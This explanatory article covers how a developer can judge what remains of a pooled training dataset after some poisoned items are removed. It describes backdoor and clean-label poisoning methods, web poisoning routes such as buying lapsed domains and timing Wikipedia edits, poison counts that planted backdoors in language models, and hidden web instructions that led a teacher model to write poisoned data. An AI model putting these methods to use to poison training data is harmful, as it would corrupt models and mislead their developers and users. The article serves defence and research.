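# Certifying the rest of a pooled training dataset after some of it is found to be poisoned

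## What a pooled dataset is and what can be certified about it

A pooled dataset, or pool, is training data that a developer has combined from several sources. A large model needs more training examples than any one organisation can write, so developers download, buy and commission the rest. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists the usual ingredients for a language model: web crawls, code repositories, books, forums, scientific articles, product documentation, text generated by other models, and example instructions written by people. A supplier is any person, company, website or model that contributes to a pool. An item is one training example, such as a document, an image or a prompt with its answer. A shard is one of the files or blocks into which engineers divide the pool for storage and training.

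Data poisoning is the planting of items that make a model trained on them behave as an attacker wants. When someone finds a few poisoned items in a pool, deleting them is easier than deciding what to do with the remainder, which is whatever is left after the known poison and anything set aside with it are removed. Discarding the remainder may waste months of work, while training on it may give an attacker some control over the finished model. Nobody can check a large remainder by reading it all, since a person who spent one minute on each of 10 million documents, for 2,000 hours a year, would need 83 years. The owner of a pool can hope for a certificate, which is a statement about the remainder, or about a model trained on it, given with its assumptions and degree of confidence.

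### What poisoned items do

The taxonomy of machine learning attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, separates poison that makes a model worse overall from poison that changes only a few of its answers. Ordinary accuracy tests usually reveal the first kind but can miss the second, which takes several forms.

A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when a particular feature, the trigger, is present in its input. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built a classifier that recognised American street signs but classified a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it had a special sticker on it. To plant such a backdoor, an attacker adds the sticker to some training images and changes their labels, and the model learns to associate the sticker with the wrong label. Tests on ordinary photographs don't reveal the backdoor because the signs in them lack the sticker. Later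 training may not remove it. When Gu and colleagues retrained their network for another task, the sticker still cut its accuracy by 25% on average. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that backdoors also persist in language models that run commands on a computer. They poisoned only the first stage of training and kept every later stage clean, but the finished model still ran the attacker's command when the trigger appeared and otherwise behaved normally.

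A targeted attack needs no trigger. The attacker picks one or a few inputs and makes the model get them wrong. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an attack that changes how a speech recognition system recognizes a particular person saying a particular digit.

Either kind of attack can use items with wrong labels or items with right ones. As *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, a wrong label is a weakness for the attacker, since anyone who looks closely at the item can see the mistake. In a clean-label attack the label is correct, so nothing looks wrong. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, did this with a classifier that tells dogs from fish. Say the attacker wants the model to mistake a certain fish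 for a dog. The attacker takes a photograph of a dog, *b*, and searches for an altered version *x* that makes the following sum as small as possible:

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here *t* is the photograph of the fish and *f* is the network's internal description of an image, the list of numbers its last layer uses to classify it. The first term moves the altered picture's description closer to the fish's. The second keeps the picture looking like the original dog, with β setting how strictly. A careful person would correctly label the result "dog". In training, the model shifts its boundary to classify this picture as a dog, and the fish, whose description is close by, ends up classified as a dog too. Adding one such image to 1,800 clean ones worked in all 1,099 trials, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 points on average, from 99.5%. Those trials covered the easier case, in which only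 the network's last layer was trained. When every layer of a different, smaller network was trained, Shafahi and colleagues used about 50 poisoned images and succeeded up to 60% of the time.

The idea also applies to web text, though most of it has no labels. Some of Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents were plausible technical notes, such as a log entry for a routine software fix.

### How poison gets in

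Poison enters a pool most directly through a supplier who means harm or employs someone who does. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that developers often gather data for the later stages of training from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. They add that researchers have studied the practicality of this attack less than that of poisoning the web. Malicious contributors have already targeted services that accept data from anyone. NIST records that attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and that someone submitted near-copies of a piece of ransomware to the malware-sharing service VirusTotal so that its classifier would misclassify that ransomware family.

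An attacker does not need to be a supplier to poison data collected from the web. Hundreds of papers had assumed that an attacker could alter training data before *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed two ways to do it in practice.

Their first attack, split-view poisoning, exploits the fact that many image datasets are published as lists of web addresses and captions rather than as image files. Each user downloads the pictures, perhaps years later. In the meantime some of the domain names lapse, and whoever buys one can serve any picture from the old address. For $60, an attacker could have controlled about 40,000 images, or 0.01% of the LAION-400M dataset. Even a new dataset can be exposed. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on lapsed domains that an attacker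 could have bought for under $1,000.

Carlini and colleagues then tested whether controlling so few images would matter. They replaced 1,000 images, one in 400,000, in a private copy of LAION-400M and left the captions unchanged, since a real attacker could not edit those. The attack success rate, the share of trials in which the trained model does what the attacker wanted, was 60% for getting a chosen picture misclassified and above 90% for making a safety filter flag a harmless picture as obscene. They also bought some lapsed domains, served only an error message from them, and over six months counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They checked two of the datasets for signs that someone had already poisoned them this way and found none.

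Their second attack, frontrunning, works on Wikipedia. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots, which Wikipedia takes twice a month and does not correct afterwards. The snapshot program goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker can predict when it will reach a given article from how long it took last time, and edit the article just before then. Most of these predictions were accurate to within about half an hour. Allowing for edits that come too late or that volunteers undo before the snapshot, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of the English articles. They expected edit limits and account bans to keep the real figure lower.

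Wikipedia is a small target, however, supplying only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), who report that figure in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied comment sections across the web instead. They found comments on 3.4% of crawled pages. In simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that developers use to remove junk. Multiplying the three gives about 0.13%, which is twice Wikipedia's share. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor in every size of model they tried. At a rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to attempt roughly 190,000 pages to get that many into the final set, a task suited to automated posting. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt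 ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists with a motive to try, who discuss publishing corrupted material in the hope that future models will absorb it.

Poison can also enter after the data have arrived. *AI Data Security* (2025), a guide by the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and agencies in three allied countries, warns developers to protect stored data against insiders as well as intruders. An insider with access to the storage can alter any supplier's items, so the supplier whose name is on a poisoned document may have had nothing to do with the poisoning.

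The last route is through models that write training data. In an experiment in *Malice in Agentland* (2025), a strong "teacher" model browsed websites to produce examples for training a smaller "student". An attacker had hidden instructions in the pages, invisible to human visitors, that led the teacher to write poisoned examples. The student trained on them did better at its tasks than the clean baseline, so the poisoned data looked like an improvement. Neither the supplier nor the teacher model was malicious, so a check on the supplier's honesty would have found nothing.

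### Four meanings of "the rest is clean"

In the strongest sense, certifying the rest of a pooled dataset means establishing that no poisoned item remains. A user who knew this could train any model on the remainder, by any method, and rule out planted data as the cause of whatever the model then did. In practice, nobody can establish this by inspection, because a person or program would have to examine every item and never miss a poisoned one. Inspector sensitivity is the chance that an inspector recognises a poisoned item on examining it. If sensitivity is 99%, misses are independent, and 100 poisoned items are present, the chance of catching all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

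Inspecting every example perfectly would not certify the dataset either. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained models on small sets of poisoned examples, which failed to plant a backdoor. When they mixed the same examples with clean ones of the same task and format, the backdoor appeared. They conclude that nobody can reliably infer what a model will learn by looking at its training examples one at a time. NIST reports a related theoretical result that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature of the data without some assumption about the attack, so even a complete search depends on such an assumption.

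A more modest claim is that fewer than *m* poisoned items remain, at a stated confidence. The threshold count, *m*, is the number of missed items that a certificate must rule out because that many could do harm. At 95% confidence, if *m* or more poisoned items had remained, the checks would have found poison at least 95 times in 100. This does not mean that the remainder has a 95% chance of being safe, which would also depend on how likely the poison was to begin with. The user may conclude, at that confidence, that no attack needing *m* or more items can succeed.

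All of this depends on choosing *m* correctly, and the right value varies with the model, the training method and the attack. If *m* is 250, the certificate for a pool of 10 million documents has to rule out poison as rare as one document in 40,000. In Shafahi and colleagues' easy case, a single image was enough, so *m* is 1 and the certificate has to rule out any poison at all.

The claim can also be about the model instead of the data. It then says that a model trained on the remainder would make the same prediction even if up to *r* of the items were poisoned. Training that comes with a proof of this kind is called certified training, and NIST lists several methods, some of which train many models on separate parts of the data. If the proof holds for *r* = 50 on a certain input and the remainder contains at most 50 poisoned items, the model gives the answer it would have given without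 them, wherever they are and whatever they look like, but with 51 the proof no longer applies. To rely on the proof, a user therefore still needs some reason to think that no more than *r* poisoned items are left. A certificate that fewer than *m* remain gives such a reason when *m* is at most *r* + 1.

The proof covers only particular inputs to a model trained in the prescribed way, so it does not apply to an ordinary model trained on the same data. The answer it protects may also be wrong, since models trained on clean data make mistakes too.

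Finally, the phrase can mean that every item is what its supplier sent. This is the easiest of the four to check. The supplier publishes a hash of each file, a short code that in practice changes if any byte of the file does, and the recipient recomputes the hash and compares the two. With a provenance record, which shows where an item came from, who handled it and whether it has changed since, the user can rule out tampering after the hash was taken. This includes tampering by the new owner of a lapsed domain, or by an insider who can edit stored files but cannot replace the hashes. A user who stops trusting one supplier can also remove that supplier's items and know that the supplier did not alter anyone else's.

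Matching hashes are no evidence that the supplier sent clean data. A malicious contractor's documents will match their hashes perfectly, and so will a Wikipedia snapshot that contains a frontrunning edit. The check can also reject clean data. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six image datasets began to publish hashes. But when the researchers rechecked one set of 3.3 million pictures from 2018, 2.9 million were still online and only 1.1 million matched the originals. Websites often resize and re-encode pictures, and a strict check throws those out along with any poison.

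### The running example

Suppose a developer has a pool of 10 million documents, 250,000 from each of 40 suppliers. The pool is stored in 1,000 shards of 10,000 documents. Each shard holds documents from only one supplier, so the developer can use the shard number to look up the supplier under whose name a document was submitted. Sixty documents, or six per million, are then found to be poisoned, and the developer deletes them, leaving 9,999,940. NSA advises buyers to consider requiring a formal certification that data are "free from known compromised data". The developer could truthfully sign one now without examining any of the remaining documents, because it has deleted all the documents it knows are poisoned.

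## How much leftover poison still corrupts a model

The developer in the running example has to fix the threshold count, *m*, before searching or sampling the remaining documents, because it determines how much checking is enough. Suppose an inspector who never misses poison reads 10,000 randomly chosen documents and finds none. The developer can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 3,000 poisoned documents remain. That bound is too weak if 250 can plant a backdoor, and ruling out 250 would take a clean sample of about 119,000. A developer who picks *m* after the check will be tempted to choose whatever number the check ruled out.

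The evidence for choosing *m* comes from experiments in which researchers plant a known number of poisoned items, train a model and test whether the attack works. In some experiments, they also delete part of the poison and retrain, which is closer to the developer's situation.

### Counts that worked in language models

In earlier experiments on pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns from text, researchers assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under that assumption an attacker would need more poison to corrupt them. Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough, whatever the size of the model.

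The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learns. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a standard ratio. The other half were all 600-million- or 2-billion-parameter models, trained on half or double that ratio. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions, and trained three models for each combination of model size, token ratio and number of poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack succeeds if the model writes gibberish after the trigger and behaves normally otherwise.

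Souly and colleagues measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of the model's text, a measure of how unpredictable it is, with and without the trigger. They took a rise of more than 50 as a sign of success. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents had much the same effect on the largest model, where they made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, as on the smallest, where they made up 0.0035%, over 20 times the share.

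One likely reason is that clean text does not contradict the backdoor. If no clean document contains the trigger, the model cannot learn what should follow the trigger from any amount of clean text. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution. Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can even strengthen poison, so a developer cannot make a pool safe by adding more clean data.

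In a second set of experiments, the researchers resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned items from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on how many poisoned items the model had seen. The arrangement of the poison also had some effect. A model adjusts its parameters once after each batch of training data, and when the researchers put more poison into a batch, they needed more of it in total. With entirely poisoned batches, the attack became strong after about four batches, or some 4,000 items. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. If so, shuffling a pool before training, as developers usually do, helps the attacker by spreading the poison across more batches.

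Fewer poisoned examples were enough in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a pretrained model into a useful assistant. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. When they taught GPT-3.5 Turbo the switch to German, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave an attack success rate above 80% at each of three dataset sizes over the same range. The curve they fitted to those results implies that using a hundred times more data raises the number needed by only about five, though they warn that slightly different data could have produced a different curve. The learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, mattered much more. With 1,000 examples in total, 20 poisoned ones were enough for 80% success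 at the highest rate they tried, and 90 at a rate 16 times lower.

Later training can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 examples of German questions answered in English, and the attack's success rate fell below 30%. But they could choose examples to counter the backdoor because they knew what behaviour they had planted, which a developer usually does not. Hu and colleagues' backdoors survived later training stages on clean data that was not chosen to remove them.

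### Deleting the known poison and retraining

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, tested the obvious response to finding poison, which is to delete what was found and retrain. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, and poisoned 500 of them, or 1%. In each poisoned picture, they turned 0.3% of the pixels white in the bottom right corner and changed the label to one chosen class. They then deleted a random share of the poison, from 10% to 100% in steps of ten points, to represent the share a developer might have found. After each deletion, they retrained from scratch and measured how often the new model correctly classified pictures with the white patch.

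Retraining brought no improvement when the developer had found less than 80% of the 500 poisoned pictures. Even at 80%, the remaining 100 pictures kept the backdoor working, although they made up only 0.2% of the data. Retraining succeeded once all 500 were gone. The results were similar on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of pictures in 100 classes, and on a set of medical scans. Goel and colleagues report the same trends with 100 and 1,000 poisoned pictures, although they state the 80% figure only for 500 and 1,000.

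A developer can't apply that figure directly, because it is a share of the total poison, which nobody knows. If the 60 documents in the running example are 80% of the poison, 15 are left, but if they are 10%, 540 are left. It is safer to read the result as a count and say that 100 leftover pictures were still too many in this setting.

The researchers also tried an attack with no trigger, swapping the labels of half the cats and half the dogs. This time retraining helped steadily as they deleted more of the wrong labels. The difference fits the explanation for Souly and colleagues' result. Thousands of correctly labelled cats and dogs counteract the wrong labels, so each deletion helps a little. No correctly labelled picture had the white patch, so nothing in the training data counteracted the poison that remained.

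### Repairing the model instead

A developer who has already trained a model may prefer to repair it through unlearning, which alters the model so that it behaves as if certain items had never been in its training data. Researchers developed unlearning mainly for privacy, where a person asks a company to remove their data. The company knows exactly which items to remove, so retraining without them gives the ideal result, and most unlearning methods try to approximate that result with less computation. When some of the poison is still unknown, retraining fails, and so does a good approximation of it. Goel and colleagues tried three methods that continue training on the remaining data, and none removed the backdoor from the CIFAR models until most of the poison had been found.

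A fourth method, selective synaptic dampening, worked with only 10% of the poison identified. It involves no further training, so the model has no chance to relearn the backdoor from poison still in the data. For each parameter θ, the method estimates how strongly the model's performance depends on it, first on the known poison (*P*) and then on the training data as a whole (*D*). If *P*/*D* is above a chosen threshold, the parameter shrinks:

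θ → θ × min(λ*D*/*P*, 1)

λ sets the strength of the repair. With λ at 1, a parameter that matters 800 times as much to the poison as to the rest of the data shrinks to 1/800 of its value. The undiscovered poison is too small a share of the data to raise *D* much, so it does little to stop the repair from shrinking the backdoor's parameters.

The same method did nothing for the swapped labels. Goel and colleagues found a few parameters with ratios as high as 800 in the model with the white-patch backdoor. In the model trained on swapped labels, the highest ratio was under 200, and no small group stood out. They conclude that a few parameters link the patch to the wrong class, so shrinking them breaks the link, whereas confusion between cats and dogs is spread over many parameters that the model also needs for other things. Where the repair worked, it also reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures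 by an average of 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100.

In *Potion*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) reduced that damage by making the estimates of *P* and *D* less prone to extreme values and by lowering the threshold step by step until the model no longer gave most of the known poisoned pictures the attacker's label. They scored each repair against a model retrained with all the poison removed. Averaged over Goel and colleagues' white-patch tests, the new method scored 93.7%, the original dampening 83.4%, and retraining without the known poison 40.7%. The new method also cut the average loss of ordinary accuracy from 5.7 points to 1.4. With just one poisoned picture identified, it still scored 68%, while the original did no better than leaving the model alone.

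*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that resets the parameters most closely tied to the known poison, then retrains the model on the rest of the data. On CIFAR-10 with 100 poisoned images, it restored high accuracy on the affected images when the researchers had identified only ten. On CIFAR-100, an older and slower method did better.

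Other tests have been less encouraging, even with all the poison identified. *MUBox* (2025) compared unlearning methods in this case and found that their success varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack. Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024) studied Witches' Brew, a clean-label attack in which faint changes to training pictures make a model misclassify one chosen picture. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that Pawelczyk's group found that no existing unlearning method removed the attack's effect, even with a full list of the poisoned pictures, and that only retraining without all of them did.

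Li and colleagues start instead from one picture that the finished model misclassifies because of the poison. They use influence functions, which estimate how much each training item contributed to a particular prediction. They give the misclassified picture a random label, blur or rotate it, and recalculate each item's influence. The influence of poisoned items tends to drop every time, while that of clean items changes less consistently. Deleting the items with consistent drops and retraining brought the attack success rate below 5% for three kinds of attack on each of two datasets. The best competing detectors did so in three of the six cases.

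The developer in the running example has poisoned documents but no misbehaving model, which is a worse starting point. When Li and colleagues started from a known poisoned training picture instead of a misclassified one, their method worked on CIFAR-100 but failed against Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10. The successful repairs above were also all made to image classifiers. Newatia and colleagues did apply their method to language models, but to make them forget facts about invented authors. These results don't justify a higher *m* for a pool of text.

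### Leftover poison that did no harm

In other image experiments, dozens of leftover items had almost no effect. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Detection*, poisoned CIFAR-10 with triggers too faint for people to notice easily. They reconstructed each trigger from a model trained on the poisoned data, used it to find and delete poisoned pictures, and retrained. They missed some, but the attack success rate after retraining never exceeded 4.9% across 18 attacks on two networks. The table covers the six attacks on their larger network that started with 500 poisoned pictures from one class. The counts of leftover pictures are calculated from their reported detection rates.

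| Trigger | Poisoned pictures left | Attack success before cleaning | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Small L shape | 7 | 86.1% | 0.8% |
| Faint grid of dots | 14 | 97.3% | 2.7% |
| Small cross | 22 | 98.9% | 2.2% |
| Faint chessboard | 26 | 99.2% | 4.9% |
| Small square | 36 | 96.2% | 1.1% |
| Four separate pixels | 85 | 97.0% | 3.5% |

Some of the remaining measured success is probably ordinary model error. The chessboard attack, which has the highest figure, was meant to make the model mistake cars for trucks, and a clean model sometimes does that too.

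Here, 85 leftover pictures did almost nothing, though 100 were enough to keep Goel and colleagues' backdoor working. The threshold could lie between the two numbers, but the experiments also differed. Goel and colleagues turned about three pixels completely white. The four-pixel trigger changed only one colour at each pixel, by roughly a third of its range, so it gave the model a weaker signal to learn from. Goel and colleagues also left a random sample of the poison, whereas Xiang and colleagues left the pictures that their method had failed to recognise, which may also have been the ones that taught the model least. The two groups used different networks too, so the comparison can't show how much each difference contributed.

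Li and colleagues' work on Witches' Brew shows how much can depend on which poisoned items are left. They planted 500 poisoned pictures in CIFAR-10, and their method found only about 97 of them. Deleting those and retraining stopped the attack, although about 403 poisoned pictures remained. When they instead deleted the 403 and kept the 97, the attack succeeded every time. The comparison is not quite fair, because the method had also wrongly flagged about 2,800 clean pictures, and deleting them along with the 97 may have helped stop the attack.

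The amount of poison needed to corrupt a model also depends on the kind of attack. On CIFAR-100, Li and colleagues needed 350 poisoned pictures to make a corner patch work, but only 125 for Witches' Brew or for a faint pattern spread over the whole picture. The spread-out pattern was also the hardest to remove, and retraining helped only after they deleted nearly all of its poisoned pictures. The amount of poison that training can tolerate may also depend on how hard the task is to learn, which the lethal dose conjecture proposes as a general rule.

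### A threshold for the running example

If the developer will use the pool of 10 million documents to pretrain a language model, *m* = 250 is a reasonable choice. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in pretraining with as few as 250 poisoned documents, and that number worked at every model size they tried. The pool is also within the range they tested. If its documents average 1,200 tokens, it holds 12 billion tokens, which is the right amount for a model with 600 million parameters at the standard ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

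Deleting the 60 poisoned documents does not change how many it takes to corrupt a model. If the attacker planted 310, the remaining 250 can do as much damage as 250 did in the experiments.

Setting *m* at 250 may be too high, because Souly and colleagues tested 100 and 250 poisoned documents but nothing in between. The real threshold for their attack could be, say, 110. A certificate that fewer than 250 remain would still allow 249, and nobody has shown that 249 are harmless. A more cautious developer could set *m* at 100, but would then need a clean random sample of about 295,000 documents instead of 119,000. For fine-tuning, the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo point to a threshold between 20 and 90, depending on the learning rate. At *m* = 20 the sample grows to about 1.4 million. Against an attack like Shafahi and colleagues', in which a single picture was enough, the developer would need *m*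 = 1 and would have to read 95% of the pool.

The number could also be too strict. Gibberish is simple to learn, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviour takes more poison. Later training might also remove a backdoor planted by 250 documents. A developer who raised *m* for either reason would be relying on the attacker to choose a more complicated behaviour, or on training that has not happened yet to remove the backdoor.

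The developer can get more relevant evidence by training small models on trusted text with 20, 40 and then all 60 of the deleted documents added, and testing each model for the backdoor. Small models are a fair substitute because model size made little difference in Souly and colleagues' experiments. If 60 documents are enough to plant the backdoor, *m* can be no higher than 60. If they are not, the developer can write imitations and try larger numbers. The test works only if the developer can tell from the documents what the trigger is, and its result does not apply to a second attacker who used a different trigger.

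## What the discovery says about the poison not yet found

With *m* set at 250, the developer needs to know whether the 60 deleted documents were nearly all of the poison or a small part of it. The answer depends on how they were found. An inspector who finds 60 after reading 1% of the pool should expect thousands more, but if the inspector has read the whole pool, those 60 may be all there are.

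### Four ways to find the same 60 documents

Suppose inspectors read a random 100,000 documents, or 1% of the pool, and found that 60 were poisoned. The whole pool then held about 6,000 poisoned documents, with a 95% range of roughly 4,600 to 7,700, all far above 250. Deleting the 60 would achieve almost nothing, because about 5,940 would remain.

A random inspection also shows roughly what the missing poison is like. Goel and colleagues point out that when developers examine a random subset of their data, the poisoned items they find are a random sample of all the poisoned items. If 45 of the 60 came from one supplier, about three-quarters of the rest probably did too. This holds only for poison that the inspectors can recognise. If they can't tell clean-label poison from ordinary data, they will find none of it, however much is in the pool.

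An automatic filter can cover all 10 million documents, but it finds the kind of poison it was built to find. A filter for ordinary text followed by random tokens would catch documents like those of Souly and colleagues but miss the plausible technical notes that Hu and colleagues wrote. If all 60 documents contain gibberish, the attacker may still have planted other kinds of poison that the filter didn't detect. Examining the flagged documents carefully can't put an upper limit on how much it missed. The developer should also check which suppliers' documents the filter covered. If it ran on only three suppliers' documents, the absence of known poison from the other 37 is no evidence that they are clean.

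A tip-off covers only what the informant knows. A supplier's former employee might hand over a list of 60 documents that is complete for one attack but know nothing of any other. No search can guarantee a complete list even for one attack. The employee's list might also be only one of several batches of poisoned documents.

The last possibility is that the developer traced a model's misbehaviour to 60 documents. That poison was enough to corrupt at least one model, and the developer probably knows the trigger and can search for other documents that contain it. But someone had to come across the trigger first, so a backdoor with a more obscure trigger could remain undetected. Tracing also tends to find the items that influenced the model most, as Li and colleagues' method did with Witches' Brew.

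The difference matters for repairs as well as for counting. Goel and colleagues' repair succeeded with only 10% of the poison identified, but they drew that 10% at random, as they drew the known poison in all their experiments. The repair may not work for a developer who found the 60 documents with a filter.

### Estimating the number missed from two searches

A second search can show how much the first one missed. The method, capture-recapture, comes from biology. To count the fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them, puts them back and later catches more. If half the fish in the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, researchers began using the method in 1992 to estimate how many faults software inspectors had missed. Epidemiologists use it to estimate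 how many cases of a disease are missing from official registers.

Suppose the developer's first search found the 60 documents, and a second team then searches the pool without knowing which ones they were. The second team must search a copy that still contains the 60, or the two searches could not overlap. It finds 50 poisoned documents, including 30 of the 60.

| | Second search found it | Second search missed it |
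|---|---:|---:|
| First search found it | 30 | 30 |
| First search missed it | 20 | ? |

The second search found half of the first search's 60 documents. If it also found half of all the poison, its 50 documents are half of the total, so the total is 100. With *n*₁ and *n*₂ for the numbers that the two searches found and *b* for the number that both found, the formula is:

N = n₁ × n₂ / b = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

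The developer knows of 80 poisoned documents (60 + 50 − 30), so 20 are missing.

This formula can be biased when the numbers are small. Chapman's version corrects for that:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (b + 1) − 1 = 61 × 51 / 31 − 1 ≈ 99

*Hepatitis A surveillance*, which compares two sources of case reports, gives the usual 95% interval:

N ± 1.96 × √[(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − b)(n₂ − b) / ((b + 1)²(b + 2))]

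The interval here is 99 ± 15, or 84 to 115 poisoned documents in total. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, prefer an asymmetric interval that extends further above the estimate than below it. Their method gives 89 to 125, which means between 9 and 45 poisoned documents have not yet been found.

Even 45 is far below the threshold of 250, and below the more cautious 100. If the assumptions behind the method held, the developer could delete the 80 known documents and be fairly confident that the rest were too few to plant a backdoor. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* lists four assumptions. The population must stay the same between searches, the searchers must be able to tell when they have found the same case, the sources must be independent, and every case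 must have the same chance of appearing in a given source. The developer can meet the first two by freezing a copy of the pool and comparing document numbers, but the other two are much harder.

### When both searches miss the same documents

Some poisoned documents are easier to find than others, and two searches tend to find the same easy ones. This increases the overlap, which makes both searches look more thorough than they are. In the following invented case, the searches produce the same 60, 50 and 30 as before, but the pool contains 200 poisoned documents instead of 100.

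| Kind of document | Total | First search | Second search | Both | Neither |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy to find | 50 | 40 | 35 | 28 | 3 |
| Hard to find | 150 | 20 | 15 | 2 | 117 |
| All | 200 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 120 |

The developer would estimate that 20 documents were missing when 120 were. If the developer could tell the two kinds apart, applying the formula to each would give the right totals, 40 × 35 / 28 = 50 and 20 × 15 / 2 = 150. But the second total is based on only two shared documents. Doerfler and colleagues' preferred interval for it runs from 56 to 453, so between 23 and 420 hard documents could still be missing.

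*Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) expresses the dependence between two searches as an odds ratio, which is the odds that the second search finds a document the first found, divided by the odds that it finds a document the first missed. If the searches are independent, the ratio is 1. In the running example, the number missing is 20 times the odds ratio, so a ratio of 6 gives the 120 in the table and a ratio of 12.5 gives 250.

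Real sources can be that closely linked. Braeye, Verheagen and colleagues (2016), in *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology with Applications to Pertussis and Pneumococcal Invasive Disease*, found that Belgian laboratories in one disease surveillance network had 12.7 times the odds of belonging to another, compared with laboratories outside the first. Two poison filters could also be linked if their makers had learned from the same published attacks. A second team that searches for documents similar to the first team's finds creates the same problem. A team that deliberately looks elsewhere instead reduces the overlap and makes the estimate too high.

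Adding a third search helps somewhat, because the developer can then estimate the dependence between pairs of searches. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources for this reason. But three may not be enough. Braeye and colleagues simulated 5,000 cases of disease and three surveillance systems. In their most complicated scenario, older patients and those near participating laboratories were easier to detect, and some systems passed cases on to others. A standard model that allowed for dependence between every pair of systems still underestimated the total by 1,416 cases on average, or 28%. All the capture-recapture estimates were nevertheless closer to the truth than a simple count of the known cases.

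Software engineers have had similar results. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) tested the estimates on requirements documents with a known number of planted defects. The estimates were usually too low, and with fewer than four inspectors no method was accurate enough by their standard. El-Emam and Laitenberger were more positive about using two inspectors, but they studied the easier question of whether a team should inspect a document again. In their simulations, using Chapman's formula to decide worked better than the common practice of never reinspecting. The developer could use the formula in the same way, treating a high estimate as a good reason to keep searching but not relying on a low one to stop.

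More searches give no information about poison that none of them can detect. Suppose the pool also contains 5,000 clean-label documents that look ordinary to both teams. The counts would still be 60, 50 and 30. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) show in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* that every estimate of the unseen cases depends on an assumption about how they relate to the seen ones, and that the data cannot test this assumption. Two models can fit the same counts equally well and give totals that differ by any amount. They conclude that nobody should publish an estimate from a dataset if nobody can justify such an assumption for it.

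If the second search is a random sample read by inspectors, it is independent of the first. Doerfler and colleagues did this for 1,029 breast cancer patients in Atlanta. Hospitals had reported 64 confirmed recurrences. Reviewers checked the records of 200 random patients and found 31 recurrences, 12 of which the hospitals had reported. Chapman's formula gives a total of 159, with an interval from 120 to 263, so the hospitals had probably missed more than half.

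The random sample didn't depend on the hospitals' reports, so it didn't matter how unrepresentative those reports were. But about one patient in six had a recurrence, whereas poison is rare. If the pool contains 100 poisoned documents, a random sample of 119,000 would include about one of them. To find 50, an inspector would have to read half the pool. The method also depends on the inspector recognising poison on sight.

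### Planting test documents

The developer can directly measure how well a search works by seeding the pool, which means planting test documents and counting how many the search finds. For example, the developer could write 100 imitations of the gibberish documents and 100 plausible technical notes in the style of Hu and colleagues, each containing a made-up trigger. The developer would then scatter them through a copy of the pool, under every supplier's name, without telling the searchers which documents are planted. Nobody trains on this copy, so the test documents can do no harm.

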